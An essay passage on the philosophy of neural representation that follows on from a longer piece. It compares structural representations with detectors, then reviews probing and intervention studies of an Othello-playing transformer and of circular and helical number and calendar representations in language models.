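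Morgan argues that the distinction between receptors and structural representations fails. The metal strip in a thermostat, one of Ramsey's receptors, bends in proportion to the temperature, so its possible states match the possible temperatures, and the heating system uses this match. Ramsey also gives the example of a man who plants a tree for shade. The length of its shadow depends on the sun's height, but the man doesn't use the shadow to represent the sun. Morgan points out that the shadow's length is also homomorphic to the sun's height, so the example counts equally against structural representations. Ramsey could answer that a structural representation has to guide behaviour towards the thing it represents, and the shadow doesn't guide anyone's behaviour towards the sun, but Fred Dretske's theory of receptors already requires such guidance.

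Morgan thinks structural representations can't explain what is special about minds, because they are so common that even plants have them. He doesn't conclude that brains lack representations. In his view, people see a contrast between structural representations and receptors because they are thinking of the mental models we use to remember or imagine absent things.

Morgan is right that having a homomorphism doesn't distinguish models from detectors, but how the system uses it can. A thermostat responds to one state of its strip at a time. When the room is cold, the strip switches on the heating, and nothing compares this state with the one it would be in if the room were warm. The route-planning network compares 60 milliseconds with 70 within a single decision. Shea distinguishes the two cases by whether a relation between two or more representations itself carries content. The same object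 can be used in either way. Cummins's car works out its position on the card from where it started and how far it has moved, so it relies on distances along the slot. If it constantly sensed where it was on the track and moved the pin to match, each position of the pin would work like a detector, even though the slot had the same shape.

### Checking one source against another

Mamak and Miłkowski (2025), in *Meaning from matching*, extend the two-factor approach in their Correspondence Network Framework. They begin with four conditions from the philosopher Paweł Gładziejewski: an internal structure must resemble its target, the resemblance must guide action, the structure must be able to guide action even when cut off from the target, and the system must be able to detect its own errors. They reject a strong version of the third condition because they see no reason why contact with the target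 should stop something from being a representation. The neuroscientist John Krakauer takes the opposite view, that only a model that can run independently of its target counts as a representation. Shea replies that running offline makes a representation easier to recognise but isn't what makes it one.

To define resemblance, Mamak and Miłkowski compare two ways of sorting things. In the rat's case, one could sort its visits by place, and sort bursts of activity by which cell fires most. Let *f* take each place to a cell, and let *g* take each burst to the visit during which it happened. The two ways of sorting match perfectly if, for every burst *b* and every place *a*,

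*g*(*b*) was a visit to *a* if and only if *f*(*a*) fired most in *b*.

Because real matches are imperfect, Mamak and Miłkowski require the correspondence to hold only for some bursts and some places, and allow it to hold to a degree. Almost any two ways of sorting would pass this test, so their account has to rely mostly on the conditions about action and error.

Here "network" means that the same brain activity can take part in several correspondences at once, which lets a system check them against each other. A rat's remembered path through a doorway might conflict with the sight of a closed door. There is some evidence that rats revise their maps when this happens. *Constructing future behavior in the hippocampal formation through composition and replay* describes recordings from a four-room maze in which doors locked halfway through the experiment. After replay at a recently locked door,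 some cells began to fire at new places. By contrast, Mamak and Miłkowski suggest that the "bug detector" cells in a frog's eye may represent nothing, because frogs don't seem to notice any inconsistency when they swallow a dummy.

Error detection seems too strict a requirement. The rat with the 65-millisecond delay takes the longer route and may never find out that it was longer, but the best explanation of its choice is still that its brain has one of the distances wrong.

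Mamak and Miłkowski have a stronger case against Matej Kohár, who argues that the structure of an animal's internal states explains its success without any appeal to resemblance. They reply that resemblance is a relation between two things, so it can't depend on only one of them. If someone builds a wall between A and F while the rat is looking elsewhere, nothing in its brain changes, but its plan now fails. Kohár could say that the rat's brain and the maze, described separately, together explain the failure. But the plan fails because the two no longer match, which is a fact about resemblance.

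### Low grades in use, high grades out of use

Use can make up for a low grade of match. The sounds "one", "two" and "three" have no inherent order, but after enough repetition each word brings the next to mind, and children can use this sequence to work out that five comes after three. The match with the numbers is only functional, but it meets both conditions for exploitation. If rats plan routes by co-activation, the same is true of most of the match between their place cells and the floor.

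Gallistel also accepts what he calls indirect isomorphisms, where only an interpretive code relates the symbols to each other. Shea objects that a system might look up its reaction to each symbol separately in a table, without ever responding to a relation between symbols. One could still define a relation from the reactions, such as "leads to a longer walk than", but this relation would result from the system's behaviour, so it couldn't help to explain that behaviour. For a low-grade match to be useful, the relation among the internal states has to exist before later processing responds to it, as the connections between place cells do.

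A high grade of match doesn't make up for a lack of use, unless one follows Cummins. The imaginary match between hue and north is natural, but nothing uses it. A real case may be the map of the retina on the visual cortex, which is physical for adjacency. Neuroscientists still debate whether later processing responds to where the cells lie or only to how they connect. If it responds only to the connections, the layout of the map plays no part in what the animal sees, despite its high grade.

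A higher grade does make a correspondence easier to use. Suppose a rat that knows 100 places discovers another. If its brain stored the distance between every pair of places in a table, it would need 100 new entries, and some of them might contradict the old ones. In the spreading network, a new cell needs connections only to the cells for neighbouring places. Activity can then reach it from anywhere else in the network, and the rat can use the time this takes as a measure of a distance it has never walked.

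## A board game inside a network: the Othello experiments

It is hard to change how a rat's place cells connect without affecting the rest of its brain. An artificial network is much easier to experiment on, because researchers can record every activation, change any of them and run the same input again. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) experimented in this way on a small network that predicts Othello moves. They wanted to know whether a network that only learns to continue sequences memorises which items tend to follow which, or forms an internal representation of whatever produces the sequences.

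### A network that sees only moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board, which starts with two discs of each colour in the centre. Each new disc must go on an empty square and trap a straight line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. A disc can flip many times in a game, so to work out its current colour from the list of moves, you have to replay the game.

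Li and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. It had eight layers, with 512 activations per layer for each move, and a vocabulary of 60 "words", one for each square except the central four. It received the moves of a game in order and learned to predict the next one. The names of the squares were arbitrary symbols, and nothing in the input indicated that C4 is next to C5 or that there was a board.

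The researchers trained one version on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on about 140,000 championship games. On new games, the first version's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the second and 93.29% for an untrained network. To check for memorisation, the researchers trained another network without any games that began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves. Its error rate was still only 0.02%.

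### Reading the board

Li and colleagues then trained probes to predict from the activations whether each square was empty, black or white. They used linear probes and nonlinear ones, which were small neural networks. The table shows the share of squares each kind of probe got wrong in its best layer.

| Network | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
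| Trained on random games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

A probe that always answered "empty" would be wrong about 47% of the time.

On Palmer's scale, a successful probe establishes no more than a functional match, since it shows only that some mapping leads from activations to boards. Even that match can be trivial if the probe is powerful enough. The moves determine the board, so a probe that could replay a game would recover the board from any activations that preserved the list of moves, even if the network had computed nothing about the board. Li and colleagues found that nonlinear probes with more units scored higher. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the concern that the probe, rather than the network, may have computed the board. As in the music class example, the probe is free to find its own pairing.

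The best evidence against this worry comes from the untrained network. Its random weights preserve some information about the moves, so probes on it did better than always answering "empty". But the nonlinear probe misclassified about a quarter of the squares, so it could not replay games from that information. Training must have put the board, or something close to it, into a form that a small probe could read.

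### Changing the board

The probe results don't show whether the rest of the network uses the board. Li and colleagues tested this by intervening on the activations. They picked one square in a position, say one with a white disc, and calculated which small changes to the activations would most increase the probe's score for "black". They applied these changes and repeated the process until the probe classified the square as black. They had to do this in several successive layers, because the layer after an intervention partly restored the original disc.

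Li and colleagues compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting each missing legal move and each predicted illegal move as an error. Across 1,000 test positions, the network's original predictions contained an average of 2.68 errors. After the intervention, the average was 0.12.

A change that merely disrupted the network would not have produced the right moves for a particular new board. The interventions therefore show that later processing depends on the represented board, which is the sensitivity that Shea requires. They also show that success depends on the match, since the network afterwards predicted moves that were wrong for the game in progress. The correspondence is exploited, but this doesn't raise its grade, because a computer program that stored the 64 squares in an arbitrary order and looked them up would pass the same test.

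### "Mine" and "yours"

Because linear probes did so badly, Li and colleagues concluded that the network's representation of the board was nonlinear. A year later, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) showed that the representation is linear, but that it encodes whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is, not whether it is black. A linear probe reached 99.6% accuracy with the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", but only about 75% with "black", "white" and "empty", which is roughly what a probe would score if it recognised every empty square and guessed the colours of the rest.

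A little algebra shows why the labels matter so much. Let *m* be 1 if a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let *t* be 1 on black's turns and −1 on white's. The disc is black exactly when *m* × *t* = 1. Suppose that some weighted sum

*am* + *bt* + *c*

were positive for black discs and negative for white ones. The black cases are *m* = *t* = 1 and *m* = *t* = −1. Their sums add up to 2*c*, so *c* would have to be positive. The sums for the two white cases also add up to 2*c*, so *c* would have to be negative. No linear probe can therefore read "black" from *m* and *t*, although a nonlinear one can. The extra power of Li's nonlinear probes had gone partly into translating from the network's terms into the researchers'.

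Nanda and colleagues chose the new labels after the old ones had failed, which would be a weakness if the probe were their only evidence. But they could also intervene much more simply than before, by adding the probe's "mine" or "yours" direction to the activations in each layer. Flipping a disc this way reduced the errors from 2.72 to 0.10, and erasing a disc by adding the "empty" direction reduced them from 2.73 to 0.02.

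They warn against reading too much into the word "linear". A network that computes gravity might contain a unit whose activation is the square of the distance between two objects. One could call this a nonlinear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance, which appears in Newton's law. Whether the representation counts as linear depends on which relation one names, as with Palmer's grades.

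An accuracy of 99.6% also sounds more impressive than it is, because much of the board is easy to get right. In the first of the eight layers, Nanda's probe was already right for 90.9% of squares. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes judging a probe by how far it gets from a floor, which is the score that simple inputs already allow, to a ceiling, which is the best score that the full input allows:

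share recovered = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

If the baseline is 0.8 and the maximum is 1, a score of 0.9 achieves only half of the possible improvement. The hard part of Othello is keeping track of the flips, so Nanda and colleagues also trained a linear probe to tell which discs the latest move had flipped. It scored up to 0.97 out of 1 on a measure that penalises both missed flips and false alarms. When they subtracted the probe's "flipped" direction for one of these discs from the activations, the network's predictions moved towards those for a board on which that disc had not flipped, and the errors fell from 1.69 to 0.49. The network evidently represents flips and uses them to make its predictions.

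### Which rules are in the geometry?

The match is a natural isomorphism only if the activation space, by its own nature, excludes what the game excludes. Whether it does depends on the rule.

The best candidate is the rule that no disc can belong to both players. An ordinary linear probe for the board has 192 directions, three for each square. In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) trained a probe that learns one vector for each square and one for each of the three states, then combines them. It reached 99% accuracy with little more than half as many parameters. The state vectors needed only two dimensions: one separates empty squares from occupied ones, and the other separates "mine" from "yours". If the two players' discs lie at opposite ends of one axis, no activation can represent both at once, just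 as no rod can be both longer and shorter than another.

The geometry of the vectors also partly reflects the layout of the board. For a typical square, about 60% of the nearest vectors belong to squares that touch it on the board. The number of rows and columns between two squares accounts for 54% of the variation in how similar their vectors are. Some of this comes from the statistics of the game. When Lee and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on real boards but gave each combination of square and state a random code, distance on the board still accounted for 24% of the variation. With random colours on the squares, it accounted for 3%. The network evidently adds to this structure, but Lee and colleagues do not claim that it uses the vectors their probe recovered. If no later step depends on how close two vectors are, this part of the match has no effect on the computation, like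 the imaginary hue of the place cells.

The network's activations can represent impossible positions. Every new disc has to trap an opponent's disc next to it, so the discs on a board always form one connected group, and a lone disc in a corner can never occur. Li and colleagues included a second set of 1,000 interventions that produced boards no legal game can reach. The network's predictions fitted these boards as well as the others, with errors falling from 2.59 to 0.06. The activations allow impossible arrangements, as do the arrows between the letters of the rods, which anyone can draw in a circle. The network normally represents only possible boards because its input normally consists of legal moves.

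The activation space does not exclude illegal moves either, and such a move evidently leads to an ordinary point in it. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, found that the network rarely predicts an illegal move, although the probability rises during the game and reaches 7.1% at move 58. They also fed it games containing an illegal move. Linear probes could distinguish the legal moves from the illegal ones, and could also distinguish three kinds of illegal move: those onto occupied squares, those that trapped nothing, and those that only the other player could have made.

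Cao and colleagues also tried to detect illegal moves without training a probe on labelled examples, by measuring how much the activations change from one move to the next. The change tends to become smaller after an illegal move. Given one legal and one illegal move chosen at random, this measure ranks them correctly about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers leave open whether the network uses any of this information.

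### Many small rules

The rule about trapping discs is the same everywhere on the board, so a programmer would write it once and apply it to every square. The network seems to have learned it piecemeal. Cao and colleagues recount that researchers who examined the network's individual units in 2024 found some that handle flips on particular squares. One unit becomes active if a player has just moved to A4 while B4 and C4 are occupied, and it then pushes B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours". This is often right, because a disc on A4 may trap those on B4 and C4 against one on D4, and the discs of the player who has just moved are "yours" from the next player's point of view. But the unit doesn't check everything the rule requires, so it sometimes makes a mistake that later layers have to correct. It also doesn't respond to the same pattern one row down.

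The network's design helps to explain this. A person would update the board after each move, but Nanda and colleagues point out that a transformer would need about as many layers as there are moves to do the same. This network has eight layers for up to 60 moves, so it has to work out the current board from the whole list of moves at once, and many rough rules working in parallel may be a practical way to do that.

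Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game, the correct moves often appear in an earlier layer of the network than the correct board. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises the standard account, in which the network first updates its representation of the board and then uses it to find the legal moves. The finding suggests that this account is incomplete. As the board fills up, more of the empty squares become legal moves, so the network may have shortcuts that don't need the whole board. It still uses its representation of the board, because interventions on that representation late in the game reduced the errors from 1.99 to 0.11.

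If the network enforces the trapping rule with many separate units, the match with this part of the game is only functional. A researcher could remove the unit for A4 and leave the rest of the rule in place. Nobody can make such an exception for one patch of film, because "darker than" is always transitive. Researchers can investigate this further with *MetaOthello* (2026), which defines a family of games on the same board, each with its own starting position, rule for which moves are legal and rule for what a move changes. They can use it to study how one transformer handles several sets of rules.

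### Good predictions from incoherent maps

Predicting legal moves is weak evidence that a model has a correct internal board. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which two players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000 discs, until every column is full. A program that ignores the game and names a column at random will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

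Vafa and colleagues therefore proposed two stricter tests. In the compression test, two sequences of moves lead to the same position, so the network should allow the same continuations after both. In the distinction test, the sequences lead to different positions, and if a continuation is legal in only one of them, the network should allow it only there.

They applied these tests to transformers trained on directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. Nearly all the turns the networks predicted were legal, and linear probes recovered the current intersection more than 90% of the time. Yet even the best network passed the compression test for only half the positions. The street map that Vafa and colleagues reconstructed from its routes contained streets with impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. Random errors can't explain this, because a map reconstructed from correct routes with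 errors added at the same rate looked much more like Manhattan.

The incoherence also made navigation unreliable after detours. A network trained on shortest routes produced valid routes 99% of the time. When Vafa and colleagues replaced a tenth of its turns with the legal turns to which it assigned the lowest probability, only 6% of its routes were valid.

The Othello results depended on the training data. The network trained on random games scored 0.98 out of 1 for compression and at least 0.99 for distinction, while the one trained on championship games scored 0.00 for compression. When Vafa and colleagues replaced a tenth of each network's moves with random legal ones, 97% of the random-game network's games remained legal throughout, compared with only 5% for the championship network. Learning what experts play could explain the championship network's compression score, since the order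 of the moves may reveal something about the players even when the board is the same, but it doesn't explain the illegal moves. Random games contain many odd positions, so they may force a network to keep track of the board, while expert games may let it rely on familiar patterns.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked instead whether a network uses its supposed world model when it learns something new. They trained a transformer to predict the orbits of planets, which it did almost perfectly. Then they trained it further to predict the forces on the planets, and searched for the formula that best described its answers. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The formulas they found were nonsensical combinations of sines and cosines, and each sample of solar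 systems gave a different one. A model given the true masses, positions and velocities recovered the correct law from every sample.

The researchers assigned each Othello board a random label of 0 or 1, then trained networks on small sets of labelled games. A network that relies on the board should give the same answer for two games that end in the same position. On this measure, a transformer that had already learned Othello scored 0.703, and one that started from scratch scored 0.708. The transformer that had learned Othello was also worse at giving different answers for different boards, scoring 0.624 against 0.843 for the other. Four other types of network improved on the first measure after learning Othello but got worse on the second.

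The networks tended to err by giving the same answer for different boards with the same legal moves. When Vafa and colleagues trained networks to output the whole board, the predicted board was often wrong in places but still had the right legal moves. The match that carries over to new tasks is closer to a homomorphism that merges many boards into one than to an isomorphism.

These findings can be consistent with the 2024 result for random games because the two tests measure different things. A network can distinguish between boards when it continues a game without using them to learn an unrelated task. The rat may be similar, since it could plan routes with its place cells without using them to learn which corner has a lever. Vafa and colleagues have shown that the represented board is less useful for new tasks than one would expect of a general-purpose model, but the interventions are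 still evidence that the network uses it to continue games.

### When does a network have a world model?

Three of the researchers behind the original experiment later tried to say what the term "world model" should mean. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, start from a network that receives data *x* about a state *w* of the world. The first part of the network, *f*₁, turns the data into activations. The network contains a world model if a simple function *g*, such as a linear probe, can read a simplified state of the world from these activations:

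*g*(*f*₁(*x*)) = φ(*w*).

Here φ is the function that simplifies the world, for instance by reducing an Othello game to its current board. It also has to be simple, or at least understandable to people. Without these limits, one could choose any *g* and call its output a model of the world.

Finding a world model in a network's activations with a simple function may reveal nothing about what the network has done, because the data may already contain the model. For example, a long enough record of a single measurement can be sufficient to reconstruct the full state of a complicated physical system. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg therefore call a world model "learned" only if no equally simple function could read it directly from the input. If linear functions count as simple, then knowing which Othello squares are occupied doesn't count as learned, because a square outside the centre is occupied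 exactly when it appears in the list of moves, which makes occupancy a linear function of that list. The colours of the discs can still count as learned, because no weighted sum of the moves can keep track of the flips.

A similar condition applies to the output. If a network's task is to judge whether a review is favourable, finding that judgement in a middle layer is unsurprising. On this definition, a world model is "emergent" if it can't be recovered from the output by a function as simple as the one that recovers it from the middle layer. The Othello board passes this test too, because different boards can have the same legal moves.

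A world model is "causal" if it determines some aspect of the output in a predictable way, which researchers can test with interventions. It is causally complete if it determines the whole output. The network's model of the Othello board is causal but probably not complete, given the shortcuts late in the game. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg accept that a world model may explain only part of what a network does. They also allow for "local" models that operate only for certain inputs, and suspect that general-purpose systems contain local models at most.

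These conditions do not address Palmer's grades. The definition requires a correspondence that is simple, nontrivial and, in the causal version, used by the network, but it does not specify what makes the representation obey the constraints of the represented world. A network that had learned every flip as a separate case could meet the definition as fully as one whose geometry made illegal positions impossible.

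The definition also differs from Vafa's tests, which use only a network's outputs. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg object that a program could predict tic-tac-toe perfectly by looking up each sequence of moves in a table, and few people would say that it had a model of the game. Vafa and colleagues object that a probe may find several different states in the same activations without showing which of them the network relies on. The two approaches give very different results for the championship network. A nonlinear probe reads more than 90% of its squares correctly, and interventions on those squares change its predictions, but the network almost never allows the same continuations after two openings that lead to the same board.

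## Days of the week on a circle: a candidate for natural isomorphism in a language model

The Othello network's match with the trapping rule seems to be only functional. The order of the days of the week is a simpler structure. "The day after" leads from Monday to Sunday and back to Monday, and steps around a circle do the same by nature. A language model that placed the days on a circle and counted forward by moving around it would therefore have a natural isomorphism with the week. Several models do place the days on a circle, but the one that researchers have studied most closely doesn't count by moving around it.

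### Finding the circles

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, searched for such shapes without specifying days of the week in advance. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild a language model's activations by adding up a few directions from a large dictionary. Points spread around a circle need many similar directions, whereas a quantity that varies along a line needs only one. So the researchers grouped similar directions, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time and looked at the result in two dimensions.

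One of 1,000 groups from GPT-2, a small early language model, showed the days of the week in order around a circle. Another showed the months, and a third the years of the twentieth century. Mistral 7B, a larger model, also had circles for days and months.

Seven points can be arranged around a circle in 360 different orders, ignoring where the circle starts and which way it runs, and only one of these is the calendar order. In a search of 1,000 groups, the days could conceivably appear in that order by chance. The twelve months have about 20 million possible orders, so chance is not a plausible explanation for theirs.

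### Counting by turning

Seven days spaced equally around a circle are 360/7, or about 51.4, degrees apart. If Monday is at 0 degrees, Friday is at 205.7, Saturday at 257.1 and Sunday at 308.6. Counting forward five days means turning 5 × 360/7, or about 257, degrees. The table compares this with counting along a list numbered from 1 for Monday to 7 for Sunday.

| Question | On the circle | In the list |
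|---|---|---|
| Monday plus 5 | 0° + 257.1° = 257.1°, Saturday | 1 + 5 = 6, Saturday |
| Sunday plus 1 | 308.6° + 51.4° = 360°, the same point as 0°, Monday | 7 + 1 = 8, no such day |
| Friday plus 4 | 205.7° + 205.7° = 411.4°, the same point as 51.4°, Tuesday | 5 + 4 = 9, no such day |

The list requires subtracting 7 whenever the total exceeds 7. This step is unnecessary on the circle because a full turn ends where it began. A network can store a point on the circle as the cosine and sine of its angle, which don't change when the angle grows by 360 degrees.

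The circle, however, supplies only the return to the start. Training has to supply the order of the days and the size of the step, because a circle can hold six or eight points as easily as seven, and in any order. A model that turned by 50 degrees per day would be 10 degrees short of Monday after a week. Real models are also less regular than the example. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) reports gaps of 44 to 60 degrees between neighbouring days in Llama-3.1-8B.

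### Moving a point along the circle

To test whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues asked them 49 questions about days, such as which day is two days from Monday, and 144 about months.

| Model | Days correct | Months correct |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 of 49 | 143 of 144 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 of 49 | 125 of 144 |
| GPT-2 | 8 of 49 | 10 of 144 |

Random guessing would get about 7 days and 12 months right, so GPT-2 has the circles but can't do the task.

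In the other two models, the researchers moved the point representing the question's day to another day's position on the circle, and set the rest of that layer's activations to their average. The models' preference shifted towards the answer for the new day. In early layers, this worked almost as well as copying the whole layer's activations from a question about that day. The researchers also tried points elsewhere on the plane, inside and outside the circle. In Mistral, the answer followed the angle, which suggests the angle encodes the day.

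These interventions show that the models read the day from the circle, but not that they add by rotating around it. A model that converted the angle into a position in a list and then counted along the list would respond to the interventions in the same way.

### Why text produces circles

A circle can also arise in a system that does no calendar arithmetic. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) studied word embeddings, which assign each word a list of numbers based only on which words tend to occur near each other. If we adjust for how common each month's name is, how often two months occur together depends almost entirely on the interval between them, so December and January occur together about as often as June and July.

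The researchers proved that embeddings trained on such text must vary in waves around the year. The slowest waves are a cosine and a sine, which together trace a circle, and faster waves add ripples to it. Embeddings trained on Wikipedia had the predicted shape, and so did the activations of a large language model. The circle remained even when the researchers deleted every sentence that mentioned two months. They attribute this to the many other words that also follow the time of year. "Snow", for instance, could still link December with January.

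*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the proof to other symmetries. Whenever the statistics of a family of words have a symmetry, the embeddings form a corresponding regular shape, and circles arise when the symmetry is cyclic.

This explains why GPT-2 could have circles that it can't use to calculate. It also means that finding a circle, however neat, is weak evidence about how a model computes.

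### Seven places or a continuous ring

If the circle represented time continuously, a point between Monday and Tuesday should stand for a time between them. Engels and colleagues found some support for this in Mistral, where "very late on Monday" lay a little towards Tuesday and "very early on Monday" a little towards Sunday. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) fitted a smooth curve through the seven days in a late layer of Llama-3.1-8B. When they moved the activations along the curve, the model's answers passed through the days in order, but when they moved them in a straight line across the middle, the answers jumped between days that aren't neighbours.

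Gupta and colleagues got a different result when they moved the activations in an early layer of the same model. The output changed in seven steps: it stayed almost the same near each day and changed quickly between days. They suggest that the late layer gave smooth results because it is so close to the output.

They also found little sign that the positions between days on the circle represent anything. Mentioning a clock time shifted a day's point by at most 6.3 degrees, and phrases unrelated to time, such as "notably dusty", shifted it about as much. When they pushed the point halfway to the next day, the model's predicted time for a train changed by about a minute. An equally strong push in a direction outside the circle's plane changed it by one to two hours, so the model evidently stores the time of day somewhere else.

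A natural isomorphism with the days needs only seven separate points, not a continuous ring, provided that the same rotation takes each point to the next. But the findings rule out the stronger claim that the circle also represents the hours within a day, at least in this model.

### Numbers on a helix

The best evidence that large models calculate by turning comes from ordinary addition. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three models on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They found that each number *a* corresponds to a point with the coordinates

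*a*, cos(360°*a*/*T*), sin(360°*a*/*T*),

with a cosine and a sine for each of four periods *T*: 2, 5, 10 and 100. A single period would give a helix, a curve that winds around like a spring as *a* increases. With four periods, the point moves around four circles at different speeds.

They propose that the models add with a "Clock" method, in which attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between words, bring the points for the two numbers together, and later layers combine them into the point for the sum. For 36 + 59, the angles on the circle of period 10 are 216 and 324 degrees. They add up to 540, which is the same as 180, the angle for numbers that end in 5. On the circle of period 100, 129.6 and 212.4 degrees add up to 342, the angle for 95.

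The helix was tested in a model called GPT-J by giving the model a problem with the wrong first number and then inserting the helix point for the right one. This raised the score of the right answer by 7.21 points, compared with 8.34 for the real activations and 3.09 for a polynomial curve with the same number of terms. The helix did less well on multiplication, whole-number division and a simple equation, so these tasks may depend on other structure.

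### Adding months in decimal

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama-3.1-8B adds months by converting them to numbers. To find the month six months after August, it converts August to 8, computes 6 + 8 = 14 with the same decimal circles it uses for ordinary sums, and converts 14 to February. It does not turn its circle for months, even though it has a method for turning circles.

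The researchers located the addition in layer 18, at the end of the prompt, where the model is about to give its answer. The circle of months appears earlier in the prompt, at the word "August", but a circle for the answer can't be read reliably at the end of the prompt until layers 22 to 25. When the researchers copied the part of the activations that carries the sum from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". When they copied it from "six months after August" into an ordinary sum, the model tended to answer "14". Just 28 units, about 0.2% of those in that part of the layer, do most of the adding for numbers, days, months and hours. Without them, the model's accuracy on ordinary sums fell from 95% to 24%.

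The model's mistakes fit this account. The table shows its accuracy according to how many times the count passes the end of the cycle.

| Task | Never | Once | Twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days | 95.2% | 87.8% | 25.0% |
| Months | 100% | 68.1% | 30.8% |
| Hours | 100% | 81.1% | 17.8% |

On a circle, passing the end of the cycle would not make a question harder. Questions that pass it twice also involve larger numbers, which could make them harder for a different reason. But when the researchers copied the sums from months questions that the model had answered wrongly into ordinary addition, the model gave the right total in 63% of cases. It had often added correctly and then failed to convert the total into a month.

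This is compatible with the results of Engels and colleagues, who intervened on the circle at the word for the day or month, before any addition. The circle can supply the day in the question even if later layers count by other means. Feucht and colleagues studied only one model and only questions that count forward, so Mistral may work differently. They also didn't investigate how the model converts 14 into February.

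Even the decimal circles don't fully explain the model's accuracy. Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, extended the months task to totals as high as 96, where the same model was right only 36.3% of the time. They then trained it to make its decimal circles more regular, without training it on the answers, and its accuracy rose to 73.3%. But when they inserted the improved circles into the original model, that model reached only 37.3%. The training must have changed something else that the higher accuracy depends on.

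### Turning one curve to meet another

A task with no cycle in it gives a clearer case of a model using geometry. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025), a study by the AI company Anthropic, examines how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku determines when to start a new line in fixed-width text. The model doesn't see the page, so it has to track how many characters the current line contains, compare this with the length of earlier lines, and work out whether the next word will fit.

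The model's representations of character counts lie on a twisting curve in six dimensions, not a straight line, even though a linear probe predicted the count very well. When the researchers replaced the activations for one count with those for another, the model changed where it broke the line.

An attention head compares two points by taking their dot product, multiplying matching coordinates and adding the results. If the model stored the character count and the line width as single numbers, their dot product would be the count times the width. A line with 45 of its 50 characters filled would give 2,250, while one with 50 of 100 filled would give 5,000, although it has far more room left. No threshold on the product could separate nearly full lines from half-empty ones.

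Suppose instead that each character is a turn of 2 degrees. A count of 45 is then at 90 degrees and a width of 50 is at 100 degrees. A count of 95 is at 190 degrees and a width of 100 is at 200 degrees. In both cases five characters remain and the angles differ by 10 degrees. If an attention head turns every count forward by 10 degrees, both pairs line up and their dot products reach the maximum. Gurnee and colleagues found attention heads that do this with the real curves, and each head has its own offset. The model can estimate how many characters remain by combining several of these heads.

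They give a second reason for the extra dimensions. If the model placed 150 counts along a single line, it would need either very large activations or very small gaps between neighbouring counts. A curve that bends through several dimensions can keep neighbouring counts apart while all the activations stay about the same size.

### Points in a space or numbers on a chip

All these shapes exist in activation space, and there is no circle on the chip that runs the model. In the idealised example, Saturday is a pair of numbers, −0.22 and −0.97, but the memory could just as well hold 5 and 5, a point far from the circle. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) describes a model's internal state as a long list of numbers that one can picture as a space. Pylyshyn's objection to Kosslyn's functional space seems to apply here too, because the arithmetic imposes the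 geometry on the list. If any arithmetic can count as part of the representation, the natural grade may again become indistinguishable from the functional one.

There is a good reason not to judge the grade by the stored numbers. Suppose that the next step reads a layer's activations *x* only through weighted sums, *Wx*. Someone could replace *x* with *Ax*, where *A* is any reversible linear transformation, and replace the weights *W* with *WA*⁻¹. Since

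*WA*⁻¹*Ax* = *Wx*,

every stored number could change while the output stayed the same. The transformation could even squash the circle into an ellipse, so the exact angles don't matter either. What survives is the return to the start. If *R* is the turn from one day to the next, the corresponding step in the new coordinates is *ARA*⁻¹. Seven of these steps amount to *AR*⁷*A*⁻¹, and since *R*⁷ is a full turn, they lead back to the same day.

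But this return matters only if the model takes such steps. In *Formats of representation in large language models*, Mallory distinguishes all the ways a medium can vary from those the computation is sensitive to. Like Shea, he holds that a relation between internal states represents something only if the system exploits that relation. He thinks attention heads are powerful partly because their dot products make relations between activations available to the rest of the model.

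A similar criterion can settle which description counts for Palmer's grades. A geometric constraint is inherent in a model's representation if it shapes what the model can compute. One test is to find states that the geometry makes identical and check whether the model confuses them.

By this criterion, a small network trained only on modular addition, where totals wrap around at a fixed limit, can reach the natural grade. Queloz and Beckmann recount how researchers reverse-engineered one such network and found that it represents numbers as angles and adds the angles. It needs no separate step to wrap the total, because angles that differ by a full turn are the same point on the circle.

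Llama's circle of months fails the test for addition. On a circle with twelve places, 3 and 15 would be the same state, since both lead to March. But when Feucht and colleagues copied these totals into ordinary sums, the model gave different numbers for them. Its activations allow a fifteenth month, which a later step has to turn into March. The match is therefore functional for counting months.

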